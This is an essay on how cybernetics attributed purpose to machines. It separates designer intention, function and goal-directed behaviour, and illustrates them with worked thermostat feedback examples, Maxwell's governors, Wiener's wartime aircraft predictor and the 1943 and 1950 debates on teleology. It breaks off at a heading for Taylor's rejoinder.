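# Purpose attribution in cybernetics and its consequences for the control of automated systems

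## Three descriptions of one machine: intention, function and goal

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s around the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field in his 1948 book. The name comes from a Greek word that Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, translates roughly as "steersmanship". One of the field's founding claims was that some machines have purposes, in a sense that scientists can use.

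People had always attributed purposes to machines, but they meant several things by it. Someone who says that a lock is for keeping burglars out is describing its maker's intention. Someone who says that a pump keeps the mine dry is describing the pump's function in a larger operation. Someone who says that a torpedo is after a ship is describing a goal, seen in how the torpedo keeps steering towards the ship when the ship turns. Much of the argument about purposive machines since 1943 comes from confusing these meanings. The confusion matters in practice because evidence for one kind of claim is often no evidence for another, and anyone who has to control an automated system, or decide who answers for the damage it did, depends on that evidence. The same confusion can arise over a trained AI system and a thermostat, but the thermostat is easier to analyse.

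A thermostat on the wall of a house has its dial set to 20 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, a circuit compares the reading with 20, and a wire connects the circuit to the heater.

The designers' intention was to make a thermostat that keeps a room at whatever temperature the owner picks. This is a historical fact about the designers, and it would remain true even if every unit had been destroyed before anyone used it. The user's purpose is what someone uses the machine for, and the designers need never have thought of it. A person who turns the dial down to 12 °C in an empty cottage wants to keep the pipes from freezing, and a person who mounts the thermostat in a shed may want to keep beer fermenting.

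The thermostat's function is what it contributes to the house. It matches fuel use to heat loss, so that the rooms stay habitable and the pipes don't freeze. Philosophers disagree about whether "function" means a contribution of this kind or the effect that explains why the part is there. Most of them want to distinguish a function from a lucky side effect. The stock example of a side effect, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), is that noses hold up glasses. Similarly, the thermostat's lit display may help someone find the stairs at night, but few would call that its function.

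The third description, the goal, concerns what the device does. When the room is cold, the temperature climbs towards 20 °C, and it returns there after a disturbance. Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps moving towards a particular state despite disturbances, whether or not anyone intended it to. Many useful machines do not behave this way. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) points out that a clock is designed with a purpose, yet its movement does not work towards any final condition. A gun may also serve a definite purpose, but nothing in its operation brings the bullet to the target.

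### Negative feedback in numbers

Suppose the heater delivers 1,000 watts for every degree by which the sensed temperature falls short of 20 °C, up to a maximum of 4,000 watts:

heater power = 1,000 W × (20 − sensed temperature)

Suppose also that the house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 9 °C. With the room at 17 °C, the gap is 3 degrees, so the heater gives 3,000 W while the house loses 800 W, and the room warms. At 18 °C, the heater gives 2,000 W and the house loses 900 W, so the room still warms, but more slowly. At 19 °C, both figures are 1,000 W and the temperature stops changing.

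A thermostat set to 20 works by negative feedback, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives actions that shrink the gap. The 20 is the reference value, the value at which a control system holds the quantity it senses. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the response. When the reading is too low, the thermostat turns up the heating, then reduces it as the temperature rises.

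A thermostat keeps the room temperature steadier than a plain heater does when the weather changes. If the outdoor temperature drops by 11 degrees, to −2 °C, a heater fixed at 1,000 W lets the room cool by the same amount, from 19 °C to 8 °C. With feedback, the room cools by only one degree, to 18 °C, because the heater is then giving 2,000 W. The thermostat needs no outdoor sensor, since the heater's output rises as the room temperature falls further below the set temperature.

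The obvious flaw is that the room never reached 20 °C. The University of Exeter's teaching notes, *Types of Feedback Control*, explain that when power is proportional to the gap, some gap has to remain or the heater would switch off. A stronger response narrows the gap (at 5,000 W per degree the room would settle at about 19.8 °C), but too strong a response makes the temperature overshoot and eventually swing out of control. Engineers usually add an integral term instead, a part of the heater signal that accumulates the error over time. This sum and the heater power both keep growing as long as the sensor reads below 20 °C. The sum can settle only when the error is zero, which in this house on a 9 °C day happens at 1,100 W.

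Most household thermostats are cruder than this and switch the heater fully on a little below the set temperature and fully off a little above it. But an on-off furnace can approximate proportional control by varying how long it runs. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* (Haidekker, 2014) gives the example of a furnace that runs for 8 minutes in every 30. A 4,000 W heater on that schedule would average just under 1,100 W.

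The behaviour also has limits. The heater cannot cool, so on a 30 °C afternoon the thermostat can only keep it off. When it is below −20 °C outdoors, the heater cannot keep the inside at 20 °C even at its full 4,000 W. Calling the device goal-directed therefore describes what it does within some range of conditions.

### Two faults

The three descriptions agree while everything works and differ only when there is a fault. The engineers meant the room to be at the temperature set on the dial, the owner wants it at 20 °C, the household benefits from that temperature, and the room stays at it.

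In the first fault, an installer puts the sensor on a cold windowsill. Suppose the sill's temperature is always four-fifteenths of the way from room temperature to outdoor temperature. With an integral term, the thermostat now holds the sill at 20 °C, so the room must be at 24 °C when it is 9 °C outside. When the weather turns colder, the sill cools, the heater puts out more heat, and the room gets hotter, reaching 28 °C when it is −2 °C outside.

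| Arrangement | Room when it is 9 °C outside | Room when it is −2 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Heater stuck at 1,000 W | 19 °C | 8 °C |
| Proportional feedback | 19 °C | 18 °C |
| Feedback with an integral term | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| The same, with the sensor on the sill | 24 °C | 28 °C |

The feedback still works, and the thermostat holds the quantity it senses at the reference value. But that quantity is no longer the one the engineers and the owner care about, so the device now steadily works against what they want. Its contribution to the house has also changed, since it now wastes fuel and makes the rooms stuffy.

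In the second fault, somebody reverses the wiring, so that the heater responds to readings above 20 °C instead of below. In the simple proportional version, with the sensor back in the room and 9 °C outside, the heater gives 2,000 W at 22 °C against a loss of 1,300 W. The room warms, which raises the power further, until the heater is at its maximum and the room is at 49 °C. If the room starts at 19 °C, the heater stays off and the room cools to the outside temperature. This is positive feedback, in which a departure from the set value causes a larger one. Cziko compares it with the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and notes that such a system, on its own, goes to extremes and cannot control anything.

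The reversed device heats the room to 49 °C because that is the limit of what its heater can do, although one evening's observation might suggest that 49 °C is its goal. If the outdoor temperature falls to −2 °C, the hot room cools to 38 °C with the heater at full power throughout, and the device makes no adjustment to keep the room at 49 °C.

A fault changes neither the designer's intention nor the owner's purpose. Whether a faulty part still has its function depends on the theory of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Cummins accepts that a part that cannot make its contribution lacks the function, while many others want to be able to say that the part still has the function but fails to perform it.

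### What would settle each claim

A claim about the designer's intention is a historical claim, supported by documents and testimony such as the specification, the wiring diagram, the patent and the engineers' recollections. It is mostly useful for predicting what people will do. The manufacturer will treat the reversed unit as defective and replace it, and the manual will describe a device that heats cold rooms. The claim is less useful for predicting what this particular unit will do tonight, since an inspector who reads its design documents will find no mistake in them.

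The user's purpose is easier to find out, since the inspector can ask. Knowing it lets the inspector predict when the user will adjust the dial and when they will give up and buy another device.

The evidence for a claim about function comes from a causal analysis of the larger system. An investigator can trace what depends on the thermostat, or disconnect it and see what changes, such as the fuel bill, the pipes or the damp in a bedroom. This analysis supports predictions about the rest of the house, including what will fail when the thermostat does and which replacement would work equally well. Those who think function depends on why the part is there will also need its history.

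An investigator can test for goal-directed behaviour by disturbing the system, for example by opening a window or bringing in an electric fire, and watching whether the heater's output changes to cancel the effect. A well-chosen disturbance can separate quantities that normally move together. In the windowsill house, a small lamp can show that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, not that of the room. Anyone who watched the house through a week of steady weather might conclude that the goal was a room at 24 °C. But when the lamp warms the sensor until the sill is as warm as the room, the room settles at 20 °C. Knowing the controlled quantity lets an investigator predict how the device will respond to untried disturbances within its range. It does not reveal what anyone intended, since a pile of scrap that happened to regulate temperature would pass the same test.

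### Feedback before anyone called it purpose

Engineers had such devices long before they had this vocabulary. Cziko traces feedback control to the third century BC, when Ktesibios of Alexandria fed his water clock from a vessel whose level he kept constant with a mechanism much like the float valve in a modern toilet tank. In the early seventeenth century Cornelis Drebbel built a furnace that kept its fire at a chosen temperature. James Watt made the principle famous with the speed governor he invented for the steam engine in 1788, in which two metal balls spin around a vertical shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve; if it slows down, they sink and open it.

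The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics in 1868. A governor, wrote Maxwell, in *On Governors*, is the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform although the driving power or the resistance varies. That is close to the definition of goal-directed behaviour above, and it makes no mention of purpose. He then drew the distinction that the thermostat has already illustrated. In what he called a moderator, the correcting force is F × (speed − V), where V is the normal speed. With a driving power P and a resistance R, the machine settles at

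speed = V + (P − R) / F

so that extra driving power leaves it running permanently a little fast. This is the room that stops at 19 °C, and by Maxwell's account Watt's own device belongs in this class. In a true governor the force moves a separate piece, which goes on adding resistance for as long as the speed is too high. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation describes this in modern terms as an integral of the error, and it brings the speed back to V.

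Maxwell also found that a governor can defeat itself. His example was a design by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, which kept a coil spinning steadily in the experiments that fixed the unit of electrical resistance. As Jenkin turned up its regulating power the corrections became faster and faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell's condition for avoiding this comes to

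Y × (F/M + Y/B) > G

Here M and B are the inertias of the machine and of the governor's moving piece, F is the governor's force per unit of excess speed, G is the resistance it applies per unit of its own movement, and Y is the friction that damps that movement. The remedy was to hang a weight in a thick liquid, which raises Y. Maxwell remarked that inventors usually missed these motions because they attended to the way in which the machine "is designed to act". He was already separating the designer's intention from the machine's behaviour, and he needed only the behaviour for his equations.

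According to the Cavendish Laboratory's catalogue entry *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, Maxwell's 1868 paper now counts as the foundation of cybernetics. That is a judgement in hindsight, but what Maxwell offered at the time was a theory of stability, and scientists had good reason to keep the word "purpose" out of such work for another seventy years.

### Why teleology was in disrepute

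Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728, but the idea goes back to Aristotle, who counted among the causes of a thing its final cause, "that for the sake of which" it happens. For example, a man walks about to be healthy. But the health comes after the walking, and a cause should come before its effect. Garson, a philosopher of biology, raises the same puzzle about the kidney, which must already be in the body before it can filter blood. It is unclear, then, how filtering blood can explain why the kidney is there, unless the future acts on the present.

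In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon and René Descartes argued for keeping final causes out of physics, and the success of mechanics seemed to support them. In the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists extended the ban to the study of animals and people. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, recalls that they treated "purpose" and "intention" as dirty words. Critics also complained that teleology brought in mysterious life forces, or minds where there were none. But in 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had rejected teleology mainly because it implied a cause that comes after its effect, and had discarded a useful concept of purpose along with that idea.

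The objection has force against the view that a future state causes a present one, but much less against the example of the walker. Von Glasersfeld replies that the man walks because he now believes, from past experience, that walking improves health. The thermostat is a simpler case. Its reference value is a setting already in the device, and the heater responds to the difference between that setting and the current reading. If the heater's element has burnt out, the circuit keeps signalling for heat all night although the room never reaches 20 °C, so a future room at 20 °C cannot be what drives it. Von Glasersfeld adds the qualification that in mechanical devices, from refrigerators to target-seeking projectiles, a user always sets the reference value. Critics pressed that point hard in the 1950s, after the 1943 paper had revived the word "teleology" for behaviour under negative feedback.

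## 1940–1943: purpose defined as error-correcting behaviour

The word "purpose" returned to science through anti-aircraft gunnery. In September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services, as Galison recounts in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994). Within a few months he and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on a machine to forecast the path of an enemy bomber, with money from Section D-2 of the National Defense Research Committee. Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996) describes how the committee took over much of the pre-war work on control systems and paid for gun directors, predictors and psychological models of the people who operated them.

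### Forecasting an aeroplane

A shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the plane would miss it. The obvious remedy is to assume that the plane will keep flying straight. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, compared his own method with a version of this one, the memory-point method, which draws a line from the plane's position ten seconds ago to its present position and extends it. For a forecast 20 seconds ahead, the rule is

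predicted position = 3 × present position − 2 × position ten seconds ago

A plane that has covered 1,000 yards in the last ten seconds should cover another 2,000 in the next twenty if it holds its course and speed. But this method of forecasting triples any error in the present position. If the tracking crew misreads that position by 15 yards, the forecast shifts by 45 yards, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only if it was within 40 yards.

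In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave some reasons why even a dodging plane might be predictable. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the aircraft. Moving the control surfaces directly changes only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and then its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to follow their training.

Wiener's first idea was a circuit that approximated pure anticipation. When he tried it on Bush's differential analyser, an early computing machine, any setting that forecast a straight stretch well also overshot enormously when the plane turned onto a new line. He needed a number to identify the best compromise between accuracy on the straight and stability at the turns, and he chose the mean-square error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the forecast and actual positions. The best method was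 the one that made this average smallest.

To find that method he used the statistics of earlier flight. The autocorrelation of a series at a lag of n seconds is the average product of each value and the value n seconds later, and it indicates how far the past is a guide to the future. From these averages he solved for eleven weights (Y), one for the present reading (X) and one for each of the ten seconds before it:

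forecast = Y₀ × X(now) + Y₁ × X(1 second ago) + … + Y₁₀ × X(10 seconds ago)

He also had to separate the plane's movements from the tracking crew's wobbles. The recorded motion showed little variation at periods of about 13.5 seconds, so he attributed slower variations to the plane and faster ones to the crew.

### The tests

Before he and Wiener had records of real flights, Bigelow built a laboratory substitute. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The operator's control set the second spot's speed, not its position, and was deliberately made to feel misleading, so that nobody could do the task accurately. One recorder traced the gap between the spots. Another received the same signal through a predicting circuit, set using statistics from earlier runs. Wiener reported a "very significant degree of prediction". In the interview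 *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Najafi and Galison (2003) discuss how visiting administrators found it uncanny that a machine seemed to anticipate a person's intentions, if only a few seconds ahead.

Section D-2 wanted to know whether real planes were as predictable. The Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina supplied the tracks of two flights, runs 303 and 304, and Wiener calculated, without any test firing, how often each method's forecast would have come within 40 yards of the plane. In December 1942 he compared his weights, derived from run 303, with the memory-point method. In January 1943 he reported another comparison, over about 165 seconds of each run, in which he used statistics from both runs to correct the sideways error of a straight-line forecast.

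| Method | Hits on run 303 | Hits on run 304 |
|---|---|---|
| December: statistical weights | 43 | 48 |
| December: line from ten seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| January: line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| January: line from ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| January: line from a fixed point, with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

On run 303 the December weights reduced the mean-square error, as Wiener had designed them to, and their forecast was the closer one at 90 of 134 points, but they produced only two more hits. On run 304 the mean-square error still seemed slightly smaller, but there were five fewer hits. The predictor's specified objective was to minimise mean-square error, which did not quite express its designers' intention to hit planes. Wiener knew this. He wrote that a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet the squared error penalises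 the second far more heavily. He used the measure because he could do mathematics with it and had found no manageable way to maximise hits directly.

The statistics also failed to carry over from one flight to another. Wiener could easily find corrections that helped on 303 or on 304, but not on both. He thought that a designer would need tens of flights, and probably hundreds. He mostly blamed the 20-second prediction time, during which a plane has a considerable chance of changing its flight pattern, whatever the pilot intends. His method would probably do better over shorter times, but at those times it had to compete with light rapid-firing guns, whose crews could watch their tracer bullets and correct their aim. He concluded that long-range prediction had reached diminishing returns and that engineers should concentrate on making predictors simple to use and quick to produce. He recommended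 further study only as part of the armed services' long-term programme.

Simpler machines did see use in the war. *Artillery Predictor* (Lovell, Parkinson and colleagues, 1946) is a patent for an electrical device, filed by Bell Telephone Laboratories in May 1941. Lovell's method smoothed the target's recent path and extended a line from it, and Wiener listed it among the methods that his own could not beat in practice. According to Och's *Computer for Coastal Guns* (1946), Bell's M-9 anti-aircraft director performed well enough that the Coast Artillery Board asked for an equivalent for its larger guns.

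### From gunnery to purpose

Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success", but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. The step was not a direct one, because the forecasting did not need the concept of purpose. Wiener's weights extend a curve regardless of what produces it. Galison points out in his interview with Najafi that if a plane rocks from side to side every two seconds, the calculation is the same whether the cause is the pilot, a fault in the plane or a gusty wind. Engineers were beginning to call such an object a black box, meaning that they could work with its inputs and outputs without knowing the circuit inside. This approach suited an enemy pilot, who could not be questioned.

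Galison says that, for Wiener, a machine that could predict the pilot's actions had captured the pilot's intention. That may be how Wiener felt about the predictor, but it fits poorly with the 1943 paper, which treats a clock as having no purpose of its own even though clocks are highly predictable.

Feedback entered Wiener and Bigelow's work through the people in the system. Most guns still needed a human pointer or trainer, and to build the rest of the apparatus around that person, they had to describe what the person did. They decided that an essential part of it was error correction. George Philbrick, a member of the same committee, made a similar point in 1945 when he remarked that people track things during every conscious moment, and that the error in alignment serves as the "datum for its own annihilation". Mindell takes his title from this remark.

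Wiener explains the idea with a pencil. Someone who picks up a pencil wills only the picking up, not the contraction of each muscle, and probably could not name the muscles. The movement then keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up. The nervous system therefore needs continuous information about that amount, from the eyes or from the sense of limb position. Syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy much of the sense of limb position, and a patient who has lost it cannot pick up the pencil without sight or some other substitute.

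If missing feedback causes trouble, excessive feedback should too, as it does in ship steering engines, which can swing further and further until they break down. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was a condition in which a patient trying to pick something up overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. He answered at once that there was. The condition was called purpose tremor, and it often went with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Wiener took this as a significant confirmation, and the three of them wrote their paper.

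### Inputs, outputs and the classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with any object that an investigator has more or less separated from its surroundings. Its output is any change it produces in the surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it in any manner. A behaviouristic study examines the output and how it relates to the input. The alternative examines the object's internal organisation, structure and properties. They call this "functional", but they don't mean function as a contribution to a larger system. An engineer who warms the thermostat's sensor and watches the heater is doing a behaviouristic study, and one who takes the back off to trace the circuit is doing a functional one.

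"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, which covers almost everything. To make the term useful, the paper divides it repeatedly. Each row below divides the kind of behaviour named first in the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object is the source of the energy in its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
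| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeful: raising a glass of water to the mouth |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | Feedback: a machine steering by a moving light. Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the path of its goal | Predictive: a cat heading off a running mouse. Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |
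| First, second or higher order of prediction | How much the object has to foresee | First: the cat. Second: throwing a stone at a moving target. Higher: using a sling, or a bow and arrow |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classes a soaring bird's flight as passive because the energy the bird controls stays outside it, in the air. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A purposeful act can lack feedback, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to reach the snake's muscles in time to alter the strike.

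The paper's orders of prediction apply to anti-aircraft guns, though it never mentions them. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, while a gunner has to foresee the paths of both the plane and the shell, which is a second-order problem. The senses also limit prediction, which needs a time axis and at least one axis of space. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can judge only distance from scent. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculate, without offering an experiment, that humans may differ from other mammals partly because animals such as rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction.

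Each division picks out a feature that interests Rosenblueth and colleagues and leaves an "amorphous remainder". They don't claim that the divisions exist in nature, and they mention other schemes, such as dividing behaviour into continuous and discontinuous. They favour this one partly because it applies equally to machines and organisms. The two differ greatly inside. A television receiver of the time built up its picture by scanning, like a retina with a single cone, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones working at the same time. But they had found no difference in kind that required a separate method of studying behaviour.

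### The roulette wheel, the clock, the gun and the torpedo

Although their theory is broad, Rosenblueth and colleagues reject as untenable the view that every machine has a purpose. They give four examples, which explain their idea of purpose better than the definition does.

The makers of a roulette wheel take great care to ensure that it favours no number, because they intend it to have no goal. The casino uses the wheel to make money. Neither the makers' intention nor the casino's purpose makes the wheel's behaviour purposeful.

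The clock serves its makers' intention without moving towards any final condition. If someone pushes the hands of an ordinary clock forward by ten minutes, it stays ten minutes fast. A clock that resets itself by radio signal would return to the right time, and so would have a better claim to be purposeful, although makers and owners want the same thing from both clocks. The historian Otto Mayr, whose work Mindell discusses, also treats the clock as the typical machine without feedback, in which commands travel only outwards from the centre.

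With the gun, the purpose belongs to the user. A soldier may fire it at a target or deliberately at random, and the gun operates the same way in both cases.

The designers and crew of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism have purposes, but after launch the torpedo also keeps steering itself towards the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

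Under this definition, a machine can have no goal even if its designer or user has a clear purpose for it. It can also have a goal that no one wanted, as when a torpedo circles back and heads for the submarine that launched it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the gun from the purposeful class, but their examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback include a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. A gun that a soldier has aimed at a lamp seems to fit that description. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but only the soldier has seen the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signals from the goal must direct it at some time. If the soldier's eyesight counts as the source of those signals, then the purposeful system is the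 gun together with the soldier. If it doesn't, the blind machine should be excluded from the purposeful class along with the gun. The paper doesn't resolve this, and the problem disappears only in the narrower class of behaviour with continuous feedback.

### Overshoot

The 1943 paper describes an instability like that of Maxwell's dancing governor. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers towards a moving light. When the light shifts, the machine turns to follow it and swings too far. The light then gives it an even stronger signal from the other side, and it swings back further still.

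A simple rule reproduces this. Let the error be the angle between the machine's heading and the light, and suppose that at each step the machine turns back by k times the error it has just read. Then

next error = (1 − k) × error

The errors below are for a machine that starts 10 degrees to the right of the light. A minus sign means that the machine points to the left of the light.

| Strength of response | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
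|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| k = 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| k = 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 | 50.6 |

With k at 0.5, the machine steadily closes in on the light. At 1.5, it overshoots every time, but by less and less, and after four steps it is as close as it would be with k at 0.5. At 2, the point between shrinking and growing swings, it swings indefinitely from 10 degrees on one side to 10 degrees on the other. At 2.5, each swing is 50% larger than the last, and the machine loses the light.

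At k = 2.5, the first correction is a turn of 25 degrees. The first 10 degrees reduce the error to zero, and the remaining 15 increase it in the opposite direction. This is roughly what Rosenblueth and colleagues mean when they say that badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation. The delay between readings matters as much as the strength of the correction. If the same machine took readings five times as often and made a fifth of the turn each time, k would be 0.5 and it would not overshoot.

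The machine with k at 2.5 also differs from the miswired thermostat. The thermostat responds in the wrong direction from the start, but this machine always begins by turning towards the light. An observer who recorded only the growing errors, and not the start of each turn, might conclude that it was avoiding the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stipulating that somebody designed the machine "with the purpose" of hitting the light. When the behaviour goes wrong, they rely on the designer's intention to say what it has failed to do.

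They then compare the machine with a patient who has a damaged cerebellum. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. Asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. (Here "function" does mean a contribution to a larger system.)

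The similarity in behaviour is suggestive evidence, and it is somewhat stronger because Wiener and Bigelow asked about the condition before they knew that it existed. But similar behaviour need not have a similar cause, and the claim about the cerebellum concerns internal organisation, which belongs to "functional" study under the paper's own division. Watching the glass can show that the control of the movement is unstable, but not which part of the brain normally keeps it stable.

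### Interpreted or intrinsic

Rosenblueth and colleagues equate teleology with behaviour under negative feedback, and its opposite with behaviour without such feedback. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, since every step of a target-seeking torpedo's course may follow from the one before.

This is much tidier than Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They describe the torpedo as intrinsically purposeful, yet an intrinsic property should be there whether or not anyone is watching, while an interpretation needs an observer, and two observers may interpret the same behaviour differently. They concede that the definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but want to keep the concept because they think it is useful.

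"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. It argues that a person who decides to drink chooses a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and that this is a physiological fact rather than an arbitrary interpretation. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain, it adds, triggers movements but not a purpose. The paper suggests that this is why physiologists had made so little progress in explaining voluntary movement. Even if the argument holds for people, it doesn't help with torpedoes, because it starts from a person's awareness of acting voluntarily, which a method restricted to inputs and outputs can't observe.

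Negative feedback is the better defence against relying on the observer's interpretation, because an investigator can test for it. But the error is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer still has to interpret which final state is the purpose.

A test like the lamp on the windowsill suggests how a purpose can be intrinsic to a machine and still be something an observer has to interpret. An observer who has only seen a torpedo chase ships will say that a ship is its goal. If the torpedo actually steers towards the loudest noise in the water, a noisemaker towed on a long cable behind the ship will draw it away and show that the observer was wrong. On this reading, "may be interpreted" introduces a hypothesis about the machine, which the machine's response to a disturbance can refute. The purpose is intrinsic in the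 sense that the torpedo was sensitive to noise all along, even if an observer mistook its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not spell this out. Their definition, as worded, sets no limit on what an observer may interpret as a goal, and their critics attacked it on that point in 1950.

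## 1950–1959: critics ask whose purpose the machine has

In October 1950 *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the 1943 paper, printed a three-part debate about it. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, opened with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow, and Taylor answered them in the same issue. He thought the seven-year-old paper worth criticizing because Wiener's *Cybernetics* was attracting more and more readers, and Wiener had described the paper there as a programme for a large body of experiments.

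Neither side disputed the concept of feedback, which both largely accepted on intuition. As Wimsatt pointed out in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (1970), Taylor and a later critic, Israel Scheffler, mainly attacked the black-box approach and the choice of the word "teleological".

### Taylor on the wording

The 1943 definition counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Taylor objected that this is too vague to exclude anything. An observer may, for example, interpret a boulder rolling downhill as making for the valley. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already conceded some vagueness, and part of the dispute was over the difference between a vague concept and a general one. "Vehicle" is general because it covers both bicycles and lorries, but it seldom leaves anyone in doubt, whereas "heap" is vague because nobody can say how many grains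 make one. A concept of purpose could therefore cover both cats and torpedoes without being vague, but it would be vague if it left us unsure about boulders.

The cyberneticians could answer by defining purpose by negative feedback instead of by interpretation. The boulder would then not count as purposeful, because it doesn't steer back towards its old path after a wall diverts it. But this definition would also exclude behaviour without feedback that the 1943 paper had classed as purposeful, such as the snake's strike.

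Taylor also noticed that the paper's definition of behaviour is so broad that a static object "behaves" when other things move around it, as a parked car does when a bus goes past. This matters little, because the 1943 classification next separates objects that supply the energy for their own output from those that, like the parked car, do not.

The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event, but Taylor also complained that it never defines "correlation". In ordinary use, he wrote, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and he assumed that this was the intended meaning. But everything stands in some relationship to everything else. The word also has a stricter use, for a constant relationship between kinds of things, and one of Taylor's examples is the correlation between the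 hands of a clock. So the stricter meaning would not obviously exclude the clock, which was the 1943 paper's own example of a machine without a goal.

The word "final" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a wall clock stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a last position, at a definite time and in a definite place, and the definition, taken literally, might make that position the clock's goal. The Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi considers this case in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), a paper on the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal". She answers, on the cyberneticians' behalf, that the hour at which the clock stopped has no bearing on how it ran before, whereas nobody can explain a homing torpedo's turns without mentioning the target. That is a good answer, but it changes the definition, which now depends on the target's influence during the run and no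 longer on the condition at the end.

Taylor also doubted, more generally, that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a hull, explodes, and leaves scrap metal on the seabed. The scrap is the last of these outcomes, yet we treat hitting the hull as the goal, perhaps because we know what torpedoes are for. The cyberneticians could reply that moving the ship changes the torpedo's course and dredging the seabed doesn't. A tester could discover this without knowing anything about naval warfare. But somebody still has to think of moving the ship, and the definition doesn't specify what to move.

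### The pursuing car

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) with an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", guided either by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference this would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour, and they clearly expected the answer "none". They argued that if the notion of purpose applies to living things, it also applies to non-living things that show the same observable traits. They had chosen the disputed words largely to stress that people and machines do not differ as objects of scientific study.

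They also held that the designer's purposes are irrelevant to whether a machine has a goal. According to Rózsahegyi, in the reply the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo is the source of the sound waves, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. The dog's builder may also have wanted a rabbit, or may have built the dog to win a prize or earn a doctorate.

The comparison between the driver and the instruments works well for steering. If the man dodges left, an investigator can measure how long the car takes to follow and how far it overshoots, and can use the same equations for both. The man also has good reason to think this way, because he needs to know how sharply the car can turn.

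But the example states the car's purpose before the analysis starts. Suppose the driver has picked up the man's wallet and wants to give it back. The car may follow the same route at the same speed until the last few seconds, when the driver brakes. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that the investigator should watch for longer or try something new, since the two drivers will act differently if the man stops and turns round. This reply is fair, provided they don't claim to infer a purpose from a single stretch of observation.

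Rosenblueth and Wiener's answer is less helpful after a collision. If there was a driver, the police have found at least one person whose purposes they need to ask about. If instruments steered, the police have to find out who set the car on the man, and whether that person meant to kill him or was testing the equipment. The steering record may be identical in both cases. This doesn't refute Rosenblueth and Wiener, who asked only about the analysis of behaviour, but it limits the use of their answer, because showing that the car has a goal doesn't show whether anyone had a purpose in sending it.

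### Taylor's rejoinder

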